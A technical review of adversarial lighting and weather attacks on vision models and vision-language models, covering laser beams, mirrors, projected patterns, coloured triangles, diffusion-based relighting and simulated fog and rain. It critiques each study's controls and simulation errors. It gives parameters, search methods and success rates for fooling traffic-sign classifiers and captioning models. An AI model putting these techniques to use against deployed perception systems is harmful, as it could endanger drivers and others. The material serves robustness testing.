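The search used a simplified form of the CMA-ES strategy described earlier. It adjusts the spread of each parameter separately instead of learning which ones should change together, which keeps it practical with thousands of parameters. The team set the number of patterns tried in each round to 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, where n is the number of colour values in a pattern. This came to about 30, which implies that each pattern had somewhere between 3,000 and 16,000 values.

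This method needs many photographs. One experiment ran for 800 rounds of 31 patterns, or 24,800 photographs. Another, against the more recent model Depth Anything V2, ran for 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns, or 54,400 photographs. At one photograph per second, these would take about 7 and 15 hours respectively, and nothing in the room could move during that time.

The team also ran the search in simulation. The resulting pattern made the right half of a locker vanish in the simulator, but had a much weaker effect when projected onto the real locker. The pattern found on the real object was about as effective in reality as the simulated one was in simulation. In other trials, the left half of a gas stove vanished, as did all of a sofa except an armrest that the light did not reach.

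With Depth Anything V2, the locker's "presence rate" fell to 0.31. The rate measures how much of the depth difference between object and background remains, from 1 (fully present) to 0 (gone).

These results come from a room built at one-twelfth scale. Covering a real locker instead of a model one would spread the projector's light over 144 times the area, making it far weaker relative to the ambient light. The researchers also did not test plain white or random light. This is a serious gap because the search starts from white at full brightness, and overexposure alone may make a surface lose its apparent depth. They acknowledge that their patterns are strong and easy to see.

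### Laser beams and spots

Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021) reduced the light to a single coloured line in *Adversarial Laser Beam*. Their attack, AdvLB, has five parameters. Wavelength, from 380 to 750 nanometres, sets the colour. An angle r and an intercept b place the line in the image as y = tan(r)·x + b, and the other two parameters set its width and intensity. The line crosses the whole image, including the background, as a beam visible in the air would.

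The program adds the line's colour to each pixel and clips any value above the maximum. The line has its full colour at the centre and fades out on either side. Addition is the right rule for light, but the program applies it to pixel values that gamma encoding has already compressed, so the simulated brightness is only approximate.

The search makes a small random change to the beam and keeps the change if the probability of the correct label falls. It can then start again from a new random beam. With one start, it fooled the classifier ResNet-50 on 72.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly. With 200 starts, the rate rose to 95.1%, using an average of 834 queries per image.

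Beams that were the same for every image also did surprisingly well. A yellow beam at 580 nanometres, 20 pixels wide and tilted by 45 degrees, had a success rate of 58.9%. Even a line one pixel wide reached 30.8%. These rates can't be used as a random-light control without adjustment, because Duan and colleagues chose the fixed settings after earlier experiments showed they were effective. They also describe the photographs in this test as randomly collected, and don't say that the model had classified them correctly beforehand. ResNet-50 gets about 22% of ImageNet wrong with no beam at all. If the images were unfiltered, the one-pixel line accounts for only about nine percentage points of its success rate, though the yellow beam's effect remains large.

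The wrong labels often name objects that are the same colour as the light. Green beams raised the share of images labelled "tennis ball" from 0.10% to 2.46%, and a king snake under a yellow beam was labelled "corn". The beam adds a cue that the classifier associates with another class, so a tester should vary the colour of the light as well as its brightness.

The team ran the physical tests with three handheld 5 mW laser pointers in blue, green and red. Indoors, they aimed the pointers at a banana, a conch shell and a stop sign against a black background, and every attack succeeded. Outdoors, the success rate on a stop sign was 77.43%. Duan and colleagues point out that ordinary noise could also cause a success when any wrong label counts as one. The black background removes some of that noise, but the direct check is to aim the same pointer at random positions. They present the attack mainly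 as a risk in poor light, and say that it still works poorly when the scene is moving.

*Adversarial Laser Spot* uses spots of laser light instead of a line and optimises them with a genetic algorithm. The paper describes this as the first light-based physical attack carried out in the daytime. A spot is more likely than a line to remain visible in daylight because its light is more concentrated. As a rough calculation, a green 5 mW pointer emits about 3 lumens, which gives around 150,000 lux in a spot 5 mm across, compared with roughly 100,000 for direct sun. Stretched into a line 60 cm long and 5 mm wide, the same light gives about 1,000 lux, which full daylight would hide. However, the spot covers very little of the object, so the attack works only if the model is sensitive to a small bright mark.

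### Mirrors, flashlights and a learned simulator

An attack may not need coloured light. *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* (Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested sign classifiers with round patches of light, using sunlight reflected by a mirror and white light from a flashlight. Similar patches appear on signs by accident, for example when a window reflects the sun.

Simulating such a patch is harder than simulating a shadow. Reversing the method used by Zhong and colleagues, by multiplying the lightness L* by a number above one, barely changes black lettering because its L* is close to zero. A real lamp produces a visible reflection there. Hsiao and colleagues found that the reversed method also fails to reproduce the way light changes the saturation of red areas, so they trained a neural network as a simulator. The network takes a photograph and a mask showing where the light falls,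 and outputs the change in each pixel's colour. Training reduces the average squared difference between the simulated image and an example of the lit sign.

The simulator's output depends on those training examples. For the digital tests, the researchers had no photographs of real light on the signs in the two standard datasets, GTSRB and LISA. They chose four images per class, adjusted the colours by hand until a patch of light looked natural, and repeated the effect at random positions and sizes. The digital success rates therefore measure how classifiers respond to the researchers' idea of what such light looks like. For the physical tests, they filmed each real sign for 20 seconds under moving light and retrained the simulator on the footage.

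The search covers only three numbers, two for the centre of the circle and one for its radius. The program changes each number slightly, measures the effect on the classifier's error and moves in the direction that increases the error. It restarts wherever the slope is close to zero. Zhong and colleagues could not get this kind of gradient estimate to work for shadows, but it worked for circles of light because the error changed smoothly enough with the circle's position.

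The table shows attack success rates with 120 queries. "Day" and "night" refer to bright and dark photographs in the datasets, not to recorded times.

| Dataset and classifier | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, first classifier | 65.1% | 94.2% |
| GTSRB, second classifier | 60.9% | 93.4% |
| LISA, first classifier | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| LISA, second classifier | 73.0% | 98.8% |

Hsiao and colleagues say the night-time increase does not appear on LISA, and suggest that LISA's many night images made its classifiers more robust. Their figures only partly support this, since the rate for the second LISA classifier rises by 26 points at night. A patch of fixed strength also changes a dark sign more in relative terms, which would produce the same pattern whatever the training data.

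In their comparison of shapes on LISA, circles succeeded in 63.2% of cases and triangles in 29.5%. But every shape had the same limit of 120 queries, and a triangle has more parameters to search, so the difference may reflect the query limit more than how harmful each shape is.

The team ran the physical tests on four traffic signs on their campus, using the mirror by day and the flashlight at night. They fooled the classifier on all four signs in both conditions. This shows that a harmful patch exists for each sign, but not how often the attack would succeed across many positions.

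Unlike SLAP, which failed in bright daylight, the mirror attack does not weaken as the day gets brighter. The same is true of the card in the shadow attack. A flat mirror can nearly double the light on a sunlit sign and increase it many times over on a sign in the shade. But the patch of light from a fixed mirror 10 m away would soon drift off the sign, because the sun's movement shifts it by about 4 cm a minute.

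Two other attacks are simpler than a detailed projection but more complex than a plain patch of light. Adversarial color projection (AdvCP) searches over the settings of a coloured projection instead of designing a pattern point by point. RFLA, published in 2023, uses reflected light in simple shapes. According to Zhao and colleagues, the only triangles it uses are right-angled ones of a single type.

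### A coloured triangle against vision-language models

Zhao and colleagues lifted that restriction in MSLA, their April 2026 attack on vision-language models. It uses the nine-number triangle and the genetic algorithm described earlier. The circle around the triangle has a radius between 10 pixels and 20% of the picture's shorter side, so the triangle covers at most 5.2% of a square photograph.

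The first test measured how well four versions of CLIP name the object in a photograph. CLIP turns the picture and each candidate name into a list of numbers, then picks the name whose list best matches the picture's. The team used 300 photographs from the COCO dataset, ten for each of 30 categories, and gave CLIP 80 names to choose from. They compared MSLA with the shadow attack, the natural-light attack and ITA, the relighting attack by Liu and colleagues. The table gives the share of correct answers.

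| Model | No attack | Natural light | Shadow | ITA | MSLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 94% | 84% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 97% | 82% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 97% | 95% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 93% | 79% | 51% | 11% |

So a patch covering a twentieth of the picture did more damage than relighting the whole scene. MSLA's triangle can also be any colour, which gives it more freedom than the two sign attacks, so the ranking does not prove that its search is better.

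Zhao and colleagues compared three objectives for the genetic algorithm that searches for triangles. OpenCLIP still got 44% right when the algorithm minimised the probability of the correct name, 31% when it used the logarithm of that probability, and 29% when the entropy term was added. The type of light was the same in all three cases, so a better search finds more harmful triangles. They did not test triangles placed at random, so how much these would lower accuracy is unknown.

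The team then gave the altered pictures to larger models that write captions and answer questions. GPT-4 graded the output, and the table shows the scores before and after the attack.

| Model | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 → 56.2 | 68 → 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 → 56.3 | 64 → 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 → 41.7 | 45 → 3 |
| BLIP-2 with a ViT-L encoder | 75.1 → 53.9 | 63 → 6 |
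| BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP | 75.0 → 49.9 | 54 → 10 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 → 59.4 | 68 → 15 |

One model described a swan as a kite. Another correctly counted three bears but answered "about 100" once the triangle was in the picture.

The search queried only an image encoder, the part of a model that converts pictures into numbers, not these larger models. The attack could plausibly transfer to them because they rely on encoders of the same kind. LLaVA, for example, is built on OpenAI's CLIP. If the triangle corrupts the encoder's output, the language model has little correct information about the image. The result is therefore weak evidence about models with unrelated encoders.

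Zhao and colleagues also suggest that larger models may resist the attack better, because LLaVA-1.6's caption score dropped only slightly. But LLaVA-1.5, which has the same 7 billion parameters, lost 22.4 points, more than the 17.1 lost by InstructBLIP, which has 4.1 billion. We can't establish whether size matters from six models that also differ in design and training.

### Why a blended triangle is not light

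The digital results depend on how the program draws the triangle. Zhao and colleagues set its transparency to 0.5 and do not give a formula. Ordinary alpha blending, the standard way to draw a half-transparent shape, works like this for every channel of every pixel:

new value = 0.5 × old value + 0.5 × triangle colour

Blending a pure blue triangle (0, 0, 255) into a white wall with pixel values of (200, 200, 200) produces (100, 100, 228). The red value falls from 200 to 100, which is a 78% loss of red light once the gamma encoding is undone. A blue lamp adds blue light without removing any red or green, so the wall should come out at about (200, 200, 255). The blended image looks more like a wall with a translucent blue sticker on it.

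The error is just as large on dark surfaces, because blending ignores reflectance and pulls every surface halfway towards the same colour. A black tyre at (20, 20, 20) becomes (10, 10, 138) under the same triangle. To produce that blue value with a lamp, the tester would have to raise the blue light on the tyre to about 70 times its original level, because black rubber reflects so little of it.

A camera's automatic exposure could lower the red value when a bright lamp comes on, but it would do so across the whole picture, not just inside the triangle. The problem also arises with ordinary colours. For a channel at 200, any triangle value below 200 darkens the pixel, and those values make up 78% of the available range.

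If MSLA uses ordinary blending, the fall from 93% to 11% measures how OpenAI's CLIP handles a translucent coloured shape laid over a photograph. That is a real weakness, but it is not an estimate of what a lamp would do. A lamp could even have a larger effect, since a strong one can saturate a pale surface in a way that half-transparent blending cannot.

The attack's strength also depended heavily on the opacity setting. It had little effect below 0.3, became much stronger at 0.5 and levelled off towards 0.7. To simulate light digitally, a tester can add the triangle's colour in proportion to each surface's reflectance, as in the OPAD equation. A cruder safeguard is to reject any candidate that lowers a colour channel below its original value.

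### The flashlight test

This objection doesn't apply to the physical version of MSLA, because its light is real. Its colours are limited to those of the plastic sheets described earlier. Zhao and colleagues describe a sheet's measured colour as a starting value that the search can change, so the search can end on a colour that no sheet produces, and someone then has to pick the closest match. The measured colour also depends on the surface behind the sheet, so a sheet that looks bright blue on white paper will look different on wood or dark fabric.

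The team filmed everyday objects from COCO's 80 categories and ran the search on frames from the clean video. They then cut out the triangle, shone it on the chosen spot and filmed again for 5 to 7 seconds with a phone on a tripod. Their success rate is the share of frames that the model misclassified. At 30 frames per second, each video contains 150 to 210 nearly identical pictures of one arrangement.

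The models ranked differently in this test than in the digital one, where OpenAI's CLIP had been the easiest to fool and EVA-CLIP the hardest. Zhao and colleagues list EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP among the models fooled more often in this test, and OpenAI's CLIP among those fooled less often. With so few objects, the reversal could be due to chance, or the blended triangles may have exploited darkening that the flashlight could not reproduce. Either way, digital scores for this attack are a poor guide to which models will resist it under a real lamp.

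For captions and questions, the team selected frames that the models got wrong. The models called a bowl on a shelf "a coffee table with a built-in sink", a backpack a vase and a computer mouse a remote control. These examples show that a flashlight can cause such mistakes, but not how often. The team does not report how bright the flashlight or the room was, so another laboratory could not reproduce the ratio between them. Repeating the recordings with the bare flashlight, and again with a randomly cut triangle behind the same plastic sheet, would take little extra work and show how much of the effect comes from the search.

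## Testing with changed lighting across a whole scene

Most of the attacks described so far change the light on a single object, while opening a curtain or moving a lamp changes the brightness, shadows and highlights throughout a room. Setting up hundreds of such room-wide changes with real lamps is slow, so nearly all whole-scene tests are digital.

### Attacks that bend the lightness curve

*ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used a simple program that changes each pixel's lightness but not its colour. It applies the same curve to every pixel in the picture, converting the old lightness, from 0 to 1, to a new one. The curve has 64 straight segments, and the attack uses the model's gradients to adjust their slopes.

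The first version required every slope to be positive, so a lighter pixel always stayed lighter than a darker one. It had a success rate of 84.33% against the classifier ResNet-50. Allowing negative slopes raised the rate to 94.24%. Starting from random slopes as well raised it to 99.04%, but the pictures looked unnatural. The final version reached 97.53% while keeping lightness within the original picture's range and penalising flat segments, which would merge different tones.

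Huang and colleagues defend the negative slopes by arguing that adding or removing lamps can also reverse which of two surfaces looks lighter. But unlike a lamp, which does this in one part of a scene, a curve does it everywhere. Suppose a white cup stands in front of a white wall, both with a lightness of 0.9, and a shadow falls only on the cup. The cup might drop to 0.5 while the wall stays at 0.9. No curve can produce this result, because it must give both surfaces the same new value. A lightness curve therefore cannot represent the outline of a shadow, the direction of a lamp or the colour of its light.

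The team also tried to recreate the lighting physically. They generated adversarial pictures of 50 objects using a simpler curve with 16 segments, set up lighting that resembled each picture, and photographed the result. The attack succeeded on 80% of the objects. In their example, a cup near some bookshelves, the main change was darker shadows. They don't report how often the classifier failed under lamps arranged without an adversarial picture to copy, so unusual lighting in general may explain some of the failures.

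The altered images were somewhat useful as training data. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on 12,000 images, half of them altered, raised its accuracy on images with corrupted lightness from 58.93% to 62.01%.

### How the Illumination Transformation Attack works

Liu and colleagues presented a more flexible method, the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA), in October 2025. It uses the sum of soft pools of light described in the first section. The main tests used three pools, each with two coordinates, an intensity from 0.5 to 1.0 and a radius from 10 to 50 pixels, so the search covered 12 numbers. When the radius is 50 pixels, a pool's light falls to 61% of its peak at 50 pixels from the centre and to 14% at 100 pixels.

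The sum produces a map of light and dark. A relighting model called IC-Light then redraws the photograph to match the map. IC-Light is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by its inputs. It works on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

In *Scaling In-the-Wild Training for Diffusion-Based Illumination Harmonization and Editing*, Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2025) trained IC-Light on more than 10 million images. About 6 million were ordinary pictures with artificially altered lighting, and about 4 million were renderings of 3D objects. The rest came from light stages, rigs that photograph a subject under one lamp at a time. The training method uses the rule from the first section that light from different sources adds up. IC-Light makes separate predictions for two lights, a small network merges them,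 and the method penalises any mismatch between the merged prediction and the correct one for both lights together. This discourages the model from changing anything except the light.

IC-Light has learned the rule from examples and does not trace rays of light through the scene, although Liu and colleagues call this relighting physics-based. *AD-Relight* (2026), which uses IC-Light to match inserted advertising banners to their surroundings, treats IC-Light's response to light as only approximately additive.

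Next, CLIP gives a probability p for the correct one of 80 object names. The score has three terms:

L = −log p + 0.1 · D + 0.01 · S

The first term grows as CLIP loses confidence in the correct name. D is LPIPS, a measure that uses another trained network to compare the relit picture with the original. It is 0 for identical pictures and rises as they diverge. For each pair of lights less than 50 apart, S adds the difference between 50 and their distance. D and S are supposed to act as penalties that keep the picture close to the original and stop the three lights from merging into one.

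The search uses CMA-ES, the evolution strategy introduced earlier. In each round, it draws 20 sets of 12 numbers, and IC-Light relights the photograph once for each set. The search runs for up to 200 rounds, or 4,000 relit pictures, and takes about 40 minutes of GPU time per photograph.

### Results on CLIP and larger models

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 300 COCO photographs. They compared the optimised lights with random lights and with the shadow and natural-light attacks from the previous sections. The table gives the share of photographs in which CLIP chose the correct name.

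| Model | No attack | Natural light | Shadow | ITA, random lights | ITA, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 94% | 84% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 97% | 82% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 93% | 79% | 67% | 51% |

The attack lowered every model's accuracy, though random lights alone account for 26 of the 51 points that OpenCLIP lost. The results for the natural-light and shadow attacks are identical to those in Zhao and colleagues' later paper on coloured triangles. The two papers probably share one set of runs, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

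The comparison with the sign attacks favours ITA. Liu and colleagues kept both sign attacks' original settings and changed only the target model. If those settings include the natural-light attack's sign-trained simulator and its limit of 120 queries, the simulator was applied to dogs and pizzas, which were not in its training data, and the attack had far fewer attempts than ITA's 4,000.

ITA might have succeeded more often with fewer lights. When the team varied the number of lights, the success rate was highest with two, yet they used three in the main tests and don't explain why. A third light may lower the success rate because the minimum intensity of 0.5 prevents the search from switching it off. It also means the search has to set 12 numbers instead of 8 with the same number of attempts.

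To test captioning and question answering, the team gave the altered pictures to the same six larger models as in the triangle test, also without a new search. GPT-4 graded the captions for consistency and the answers for correctness, both out of 100.

| Captions | No attack | Natural light | Shadow | ITA, random lights | ITA, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 63.7 |
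| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 61.6 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 53.9 |
| BLIP-2 with a ViT-L encoder | 75.1 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP | 75.0 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 62.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 63.2 |

| Questions | No attack | Natural light | Shadow | ITA, random lights | ITA, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 68 | 67 | 59 | 48 |
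| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 63 | 64 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenFlamingo | 45 | 39 | 44 | 40 | 19 |
| BLIP-2 with a ViT-L encoder | 63 | 58 | 50 | 48 | 38 |
| BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP | 54 | 53 | 54 | 51 | 33 |
| InstructBLIP | 68 | 64 | 62 | 57 | 44 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models resist the attack slightly better, but the evidence is as weak as it was for the coloured triangle. In question answering, the two LLaVA models lost 20 and 21 points, and the smaller BLIP-2 with EVA-CLIP also lost 21. Relighting can also change the correct answer to some questions, such as those about the colour of a wall or the time of day, so testers should remove these before counting errors.

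### Whether the light or the redrawing causes the errors

Random lights, chosen without any search, hurt all four CLIP models more than the optimised shadows did. This may be because changing the light across a whole scene is more disruptive than adding a single shadow. Alternatively, IC-Light may alter the object while redrawing it, in which case some of the errors have nothing to do with lighting.

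Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. They write that diffusion models tend to introduce randomness into a picture's content, because they start from noise and compress the picture, and that fine detail is hard to keep. Their training method reduces the problem, but it remained in later tests. When *HumanOLAT* (2025) applied the released model to photographs of six people, the model consistently failed to preserve eye colour and mouth shape. It also rarely drew the shadows that a person's head, arms or clothing would cast on the body.

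*3DPR* (2025) compared IC-Light's output with real photographs of faces under ten lighting conditions. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity where 1 is a perfect match, IC-Light scored 0.70 and the paper's own method scored 0.83. IC-Light had trouble with highlights and cast shadows, especially when the light was sparse and strongly directional. That is a concern for ITA, which uses only three lights. In *Neural Gaffer* (2024), IC-Light's highlights moved inconsistently as the light rotated around an object. Both papers present a competing method, which creates an incentive to look for IC-Light's faults, and neither tested IC-Light on COCO scenes.

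A neutral-light control would directly test whether redrawing alone causes errors. IC-Light would redraw every photograph under even, ordinary light. If CLIP still named 97% of the objects correctly, that would show that redrawing does not lower its accuracy on average. Liu and colleagues did not include this control. Their only baselines are the untouched photographs and those redrawn under random lights, which combine the effects of new light and redrawing.

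EVA-CLIP's accuracy fell by only 5 points under the random lights, so IC-Light must have left most objects recognisable, at least to that model. This is weaker evidence about the optimised pictures, because the search selects from up to 4,000 redrawn versions of each photograph. If IC-Light starts each version from different noise, the search may select one where a chance error spoiled a detail that CLIP relies on.

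The similarity term D also cannot distinguish a new shadow from a redrawn face, because it measures the total difference between the relit picture and the original. A small change to an important detail may add much less to D than a harmless change in the lighting of a large wall.

D also has little weight in the score. ALA's altered pictures averaged about 0.12 on the same measure. A relit picture with a D of 0.5, about four times as much, would change the score by 0.05, while lowering the correct name's probability from 90% to 10% would change it by 2.2. (This assumes that the program scales CLIP's similarities in the usual way before computing p. The published formula leaves out the scaling, and without it p would hardly move and D would matter much more.)

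The signs in the formula may also be wrong. In the supplement by Liu and colleagues, the search maximises the sum of all three terms. This would reward pictures that differ more from the original and lights that are closer together, the opposite of what the text describes. The code may subtract the two penalties, but anyone reimplementing the attack from the formula should check the signs.

A tester could separate the effect of the lighting from the effect of redrawing the picture without much extra work, for example by keeping the optimised lights and redrawing the picture from ten new noise patterns. If the wrong label appears in only one of the ten, the redrawing is the more likely cause. A stricter control would search 4,000 noise patterns under neutral light to measure how often redrawing alone can fool the model when the attacker gets the same number of attempts. The tester should also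 ask people to name the object in the relit pictures, because a picture in which people can no longer recognise the object is not an adversarial example.

### "Light as Deception" and the role of ChatGPT

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Light as Deception*, also used IC-Light, but their attack, LightD, first prompts ChatGPT to suggest two colours and a direction for the light from the photograph. A program then draws a smooth transition between the colours, and IC-Light relights the photograph using this lighting image as its reference.

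The attack then runs two searches using gradients from the target model. The first adjusts the two colours and the balance between them. The second adjusts the lighting image pixel by pixel and averages the gradient over several resized copies. Both searches look for changes that raise the model's error while keeping the relit picture similar to the original, as measured by a separate version of CLIP. Liu and colleagues chose CMA-ES because they considered IC-Light non-differentiable, so LightD suggests that the obstacle was practical rather than fundamental.

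The team tested 1,000 images per dataset. The table shows the COCO results. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones, and answer scores are the percentage correct.

| Task and model | No attack | ALA | LightD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, CLIPCap | 1.094 | 0.839 | 0.211 |
| Captions, BLIP | 1.355 | 1.251 | 0.502 |
| Captions, BLIP-2 | 1.330 | 1.178 | 0.811 |
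| Questions, BLIP | 86.5% | 79.8% | 58.3% |
| Questions, BLIP-2 | 56.8% | 51.1% | 40.3% |

ALA's lightness curve had fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, but it had a fairly small effect on these models. ALA can change only 64 slopes, while LightD can change every pixel of the lighting image.

Starting the search from ChatGPT's colours made the attack only slightly stronger. BLIP-2's caption score fell to 0.811 with those colours and to 0.829 with random ones. Yang and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's suggestions help mainly by making the pictures look more natural. Searching over colours and balance alone reduced the score from 1.330 to 1.136, while searching over the lighting image alone reduced it to 0.868.

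A person could roughly recreate two colours blending across a scene with a pair of coloured lamps. A lighting image with freely chosen pixels is closer to an ordinary pixel attack applied to the photograph through IC-Light. The 15% fall from the colour search is therefore a better estimate of the effect of real lighting than the 39% fall from the full attack.

Yang and colleagues rejected IC-Light's two standard modes, which use a text description or a background picture as a guide, because both altered the content of the photograph, especially the background. They say that using a plain lighting image instead avoids this, and they show examples, but they also lack a neutral-light control. Neither team tried to reproduce its lighting with real lamps.

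### Relit photographs and three-dimensional scenes

A 3D renderer avoids the redrawing problem because it computes the picture from a description of the scene, including the shapes, materials, lamps and camera. The tester can move a lamp and leave everything else in that description unchanged. Rendering the scene under its original lamps also provides the neutral control that ITA lacks.

Attacks of this kind predate IC-Light. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) used a differentiable renderer, which can calculate how a small change in the scene would alter each pixel. The paper described the surrounding light with 147 numbers, which set the strength of red, green and blue in each of 49 smooth patterns called spherical harmonics. The researchers followed the gradient through the classifier and the renderer to find lighting that fooled the classifier, ResNet-101. They could also optimise the light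 for several camera positions at once.

When the researchers limited the light to a realistic three-parameter model of the daytime sky, adversarial lighting still existed but was harder to find. An attack rate for unrestricted light may therefore be a poor measure of the risk outdoors. Even the 147 numbers can't represent every real light, because they describe smooth patterns, which blur a source as small as the sun.

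Few researchers followed this up. The survey *RenderBender* (2024) lists only two works that attack scene lighting through a differentiable renderer, and attributes the small number to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a scene.

UNDREAM, a newer tool from Phute, Hull and colleagues (*Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, 2025), fills part of this gap. It combines Unreal Engine, a game engine that renders realistic scenes but doesn't produce gradients, with Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer. Unreal Engine renders the scene, and the target model processes the picture. UNDREAM passes the resulting gradients to Mitsuba, which holds a copy of the object and camera in the same positions. Mitsuba uses the gradients to update the pattern on the object's surface, and the new pattern goes back into Unreal Engine for the next round.

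UNDREAM optimises the object's surface, while the tester chooses the lamps and weather, so it is not yet a lighting attack and its results don't measure the harm that light can do. With no limit on changes to the surface, its attacks reduced classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%. For object detection, the paper's text gives a final score of 6.9%, but its results table gives 14.3% for one attack and 15.8% for the other. Phute and colleagues show the same city and park in sun, in rain and at night, but don't report how well the attacks worked in each.

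A tester could still use the Unreal Engine half of UNDREAM for lighting. CMA-ES needs only a score for each picture, so it could search over the position, colour and strength of Unreal's lamps without gradients. A search with gradients would take more work. The conversion to Mitsuba that Phute and colleagues describe covers the positions and rotations of objects and the camera, so the tester would have to add the lamps.

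The two approaches differ most in their shadows. A renderer works from a 3D model of the scene, so it can place a chair's shadow correctly on the floor and up the wall. IC-Light has to estimate the shape of the room from one photograph. If the photograph already contains a hard shadow, IC-Light must also remove it before adding a new one. A test that depends on where a shadow falls should therefore use a renderer.

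Rendered reflections can only be as accurate as the renderer's description of the materials. A highlight will move consistently as the lamp moves, but a car modelled with the wrong paint will shine in the wrong way. Differentiable renderers may add further errors. *MeshAdv* (2018), an early attack on the shapes of 3D objects, notes that making its renderer differentiable required simplifying assumptions about materials, lighting and the light that surfaces reflect onto each other.

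Relit photographs contain real clutter, wear and texture, which take a lot of work to model in a rendered scene. A perception model may also fail on a rendered scene because it looks artificial, so the tester first needs to measure the model's accuracy under ordinary rendered light. Relit photographs are the practical choice for a quick search across many kinds of objects, as long as the test includes a neutral-light control.

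Wang, Kaya and colleagues (2026) write in *WildRelight* that the real-world performance of single-photograph relighting methods is still largely unverified, and they built a collection of outdoor scenes to test it. *PI-Light* describes relighting a full image, rather than an object cut out from its background, as still difficult, partly because suitable training pictures are hard to collect. Until tests like those in *WildRelight* cover the relighter in use, a tester can photograph a few scenes before and after switching on a real lamp, and check whether the relighter predicts the second photograph from the first.

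## Testing with rain, fog and snow

Weather changes the light that reaches a camera in three places. In the air, fog scatters light across the whole view, while raindrops and snowflakes add small bright marks that have moved by the next frame. On the lens, a drop of water bends and blurs the light from one part of the view in every frame until the drop runs off. On surfaces, snow hides paint and lettering, while water darkens a road and makes it reflect the sky and headlights. A model that works in falling rain may still fail when there are a few drops on the camera lens, so a test report should state which of these effects the tester simulated.

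### How fog changes a pixel

Light from an object fades on its way through fog, and the fog scatters daylight into the camera. The standard formula for this is the Koschmieder model:

light reaching the camera = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the light that leaves the object, A is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance in metres, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog. A higher attenuation coefficient β means denser fog. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) adds artificial fog to driving images, with a β of 0.03 for light fog, 0.06 for moderate, 0.09 for heavy and 0.12 for very heavy.

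The table applies the formula to the red traffic sign from the first section, with a white border that reflects 0.90 of every colour. The fog is light, with a brightness A of 0.80.

| Distance | Object light left (t) | Red face | White border |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 100% | (0.60, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.90, 0.90) |
| 20 m | 55% | (0.69, 0.39, 0.39) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85) |
| 80 m | 9% | (0.78, 0.73, 0.73) | (0.81, 0.81, 0.81) |

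At 20 m, the sign is pale but still clearly red. At 80 m, its red value is only 7% higher than its green value, and the face and border have almost merged. Very heavy fog (β = 0.12) has the same effect on a sign at 20 m, because the effect depends only on β × d, and 0.12 × 20 = 0.03 × 80.

The names for these densities can mislead. In "light" fog, with a β of 0.03, contrast falls to 5% at about 100 m, while meteorologists use the word fog for any visibility below 1 km. "Light" fog is therefore a fairly severe test for a model, and testers should report β instead of a label.

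The formula also needs the distance to every point in the picture. Ordinary photographs do not record this, so the 2026 fog study used estimated depth maps. The formula applies to light intensity, not to gamma-encoded pixel values. A program that ignores the encoding would give the sign's green value at 20 m as 0.27 instead of 0.39, which makes dark surfaces look clearer than they would in real fog.

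### Rain against vision-language models

A search can vary the parameters of rain, fog or snow much as it would those of a lamp. To keep the picture plausible, the tester limits the range of these parameters and penalises large differences from the original picture.

*A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attacks CLIP in this way. The first stage of its search lays a fixed pattern of rain over the photograph and adjusts only the pattern's opacity, between 2% and 70%. The second stage uses CMA-ES to vary the rain's brightness, density, direction and blur, and the length and width of its streaks. It also adds soft pools of light like those in ITA, but multiplies them into the picture instead of having IC-Light redraw it. A pixel outside every pool keeps half of its stored value. The search looks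 for settings that make the highest-scoring wrong name beat the correct one by a set margin, with penalties for changing the picture's structure and overall brightness.

The team used the same 300 COCO photographs as Liu and colleagues. The table gives the share that CLIP named correctly. The two middle columns are for versions of the attack that left out either the rain or the pools of light.

| Model | No attack | Light only | Rain only | Rain and light |
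|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 85% | 61% | 35% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 53% | 42% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 85% | 67% | 58% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 73% | 66% | 54% |

Rain causes most of the loss in accuracy, and the combined attack beats ITA on every model except OpenAI's CLIP. In the light-only column, OpenCLIP still has 85% accuracy after a search over multiplied light. ITA reduced its accuracy to 46% with optimised lights and to 71% with random ones. This difference fits the suspicion, raised in the previous section, that IC-Light's redrawing causes some errors itself. But the two attacks also differ in the strength of their lights and in their penalties, so the comparison can't confirm that suspicion or rule it out.

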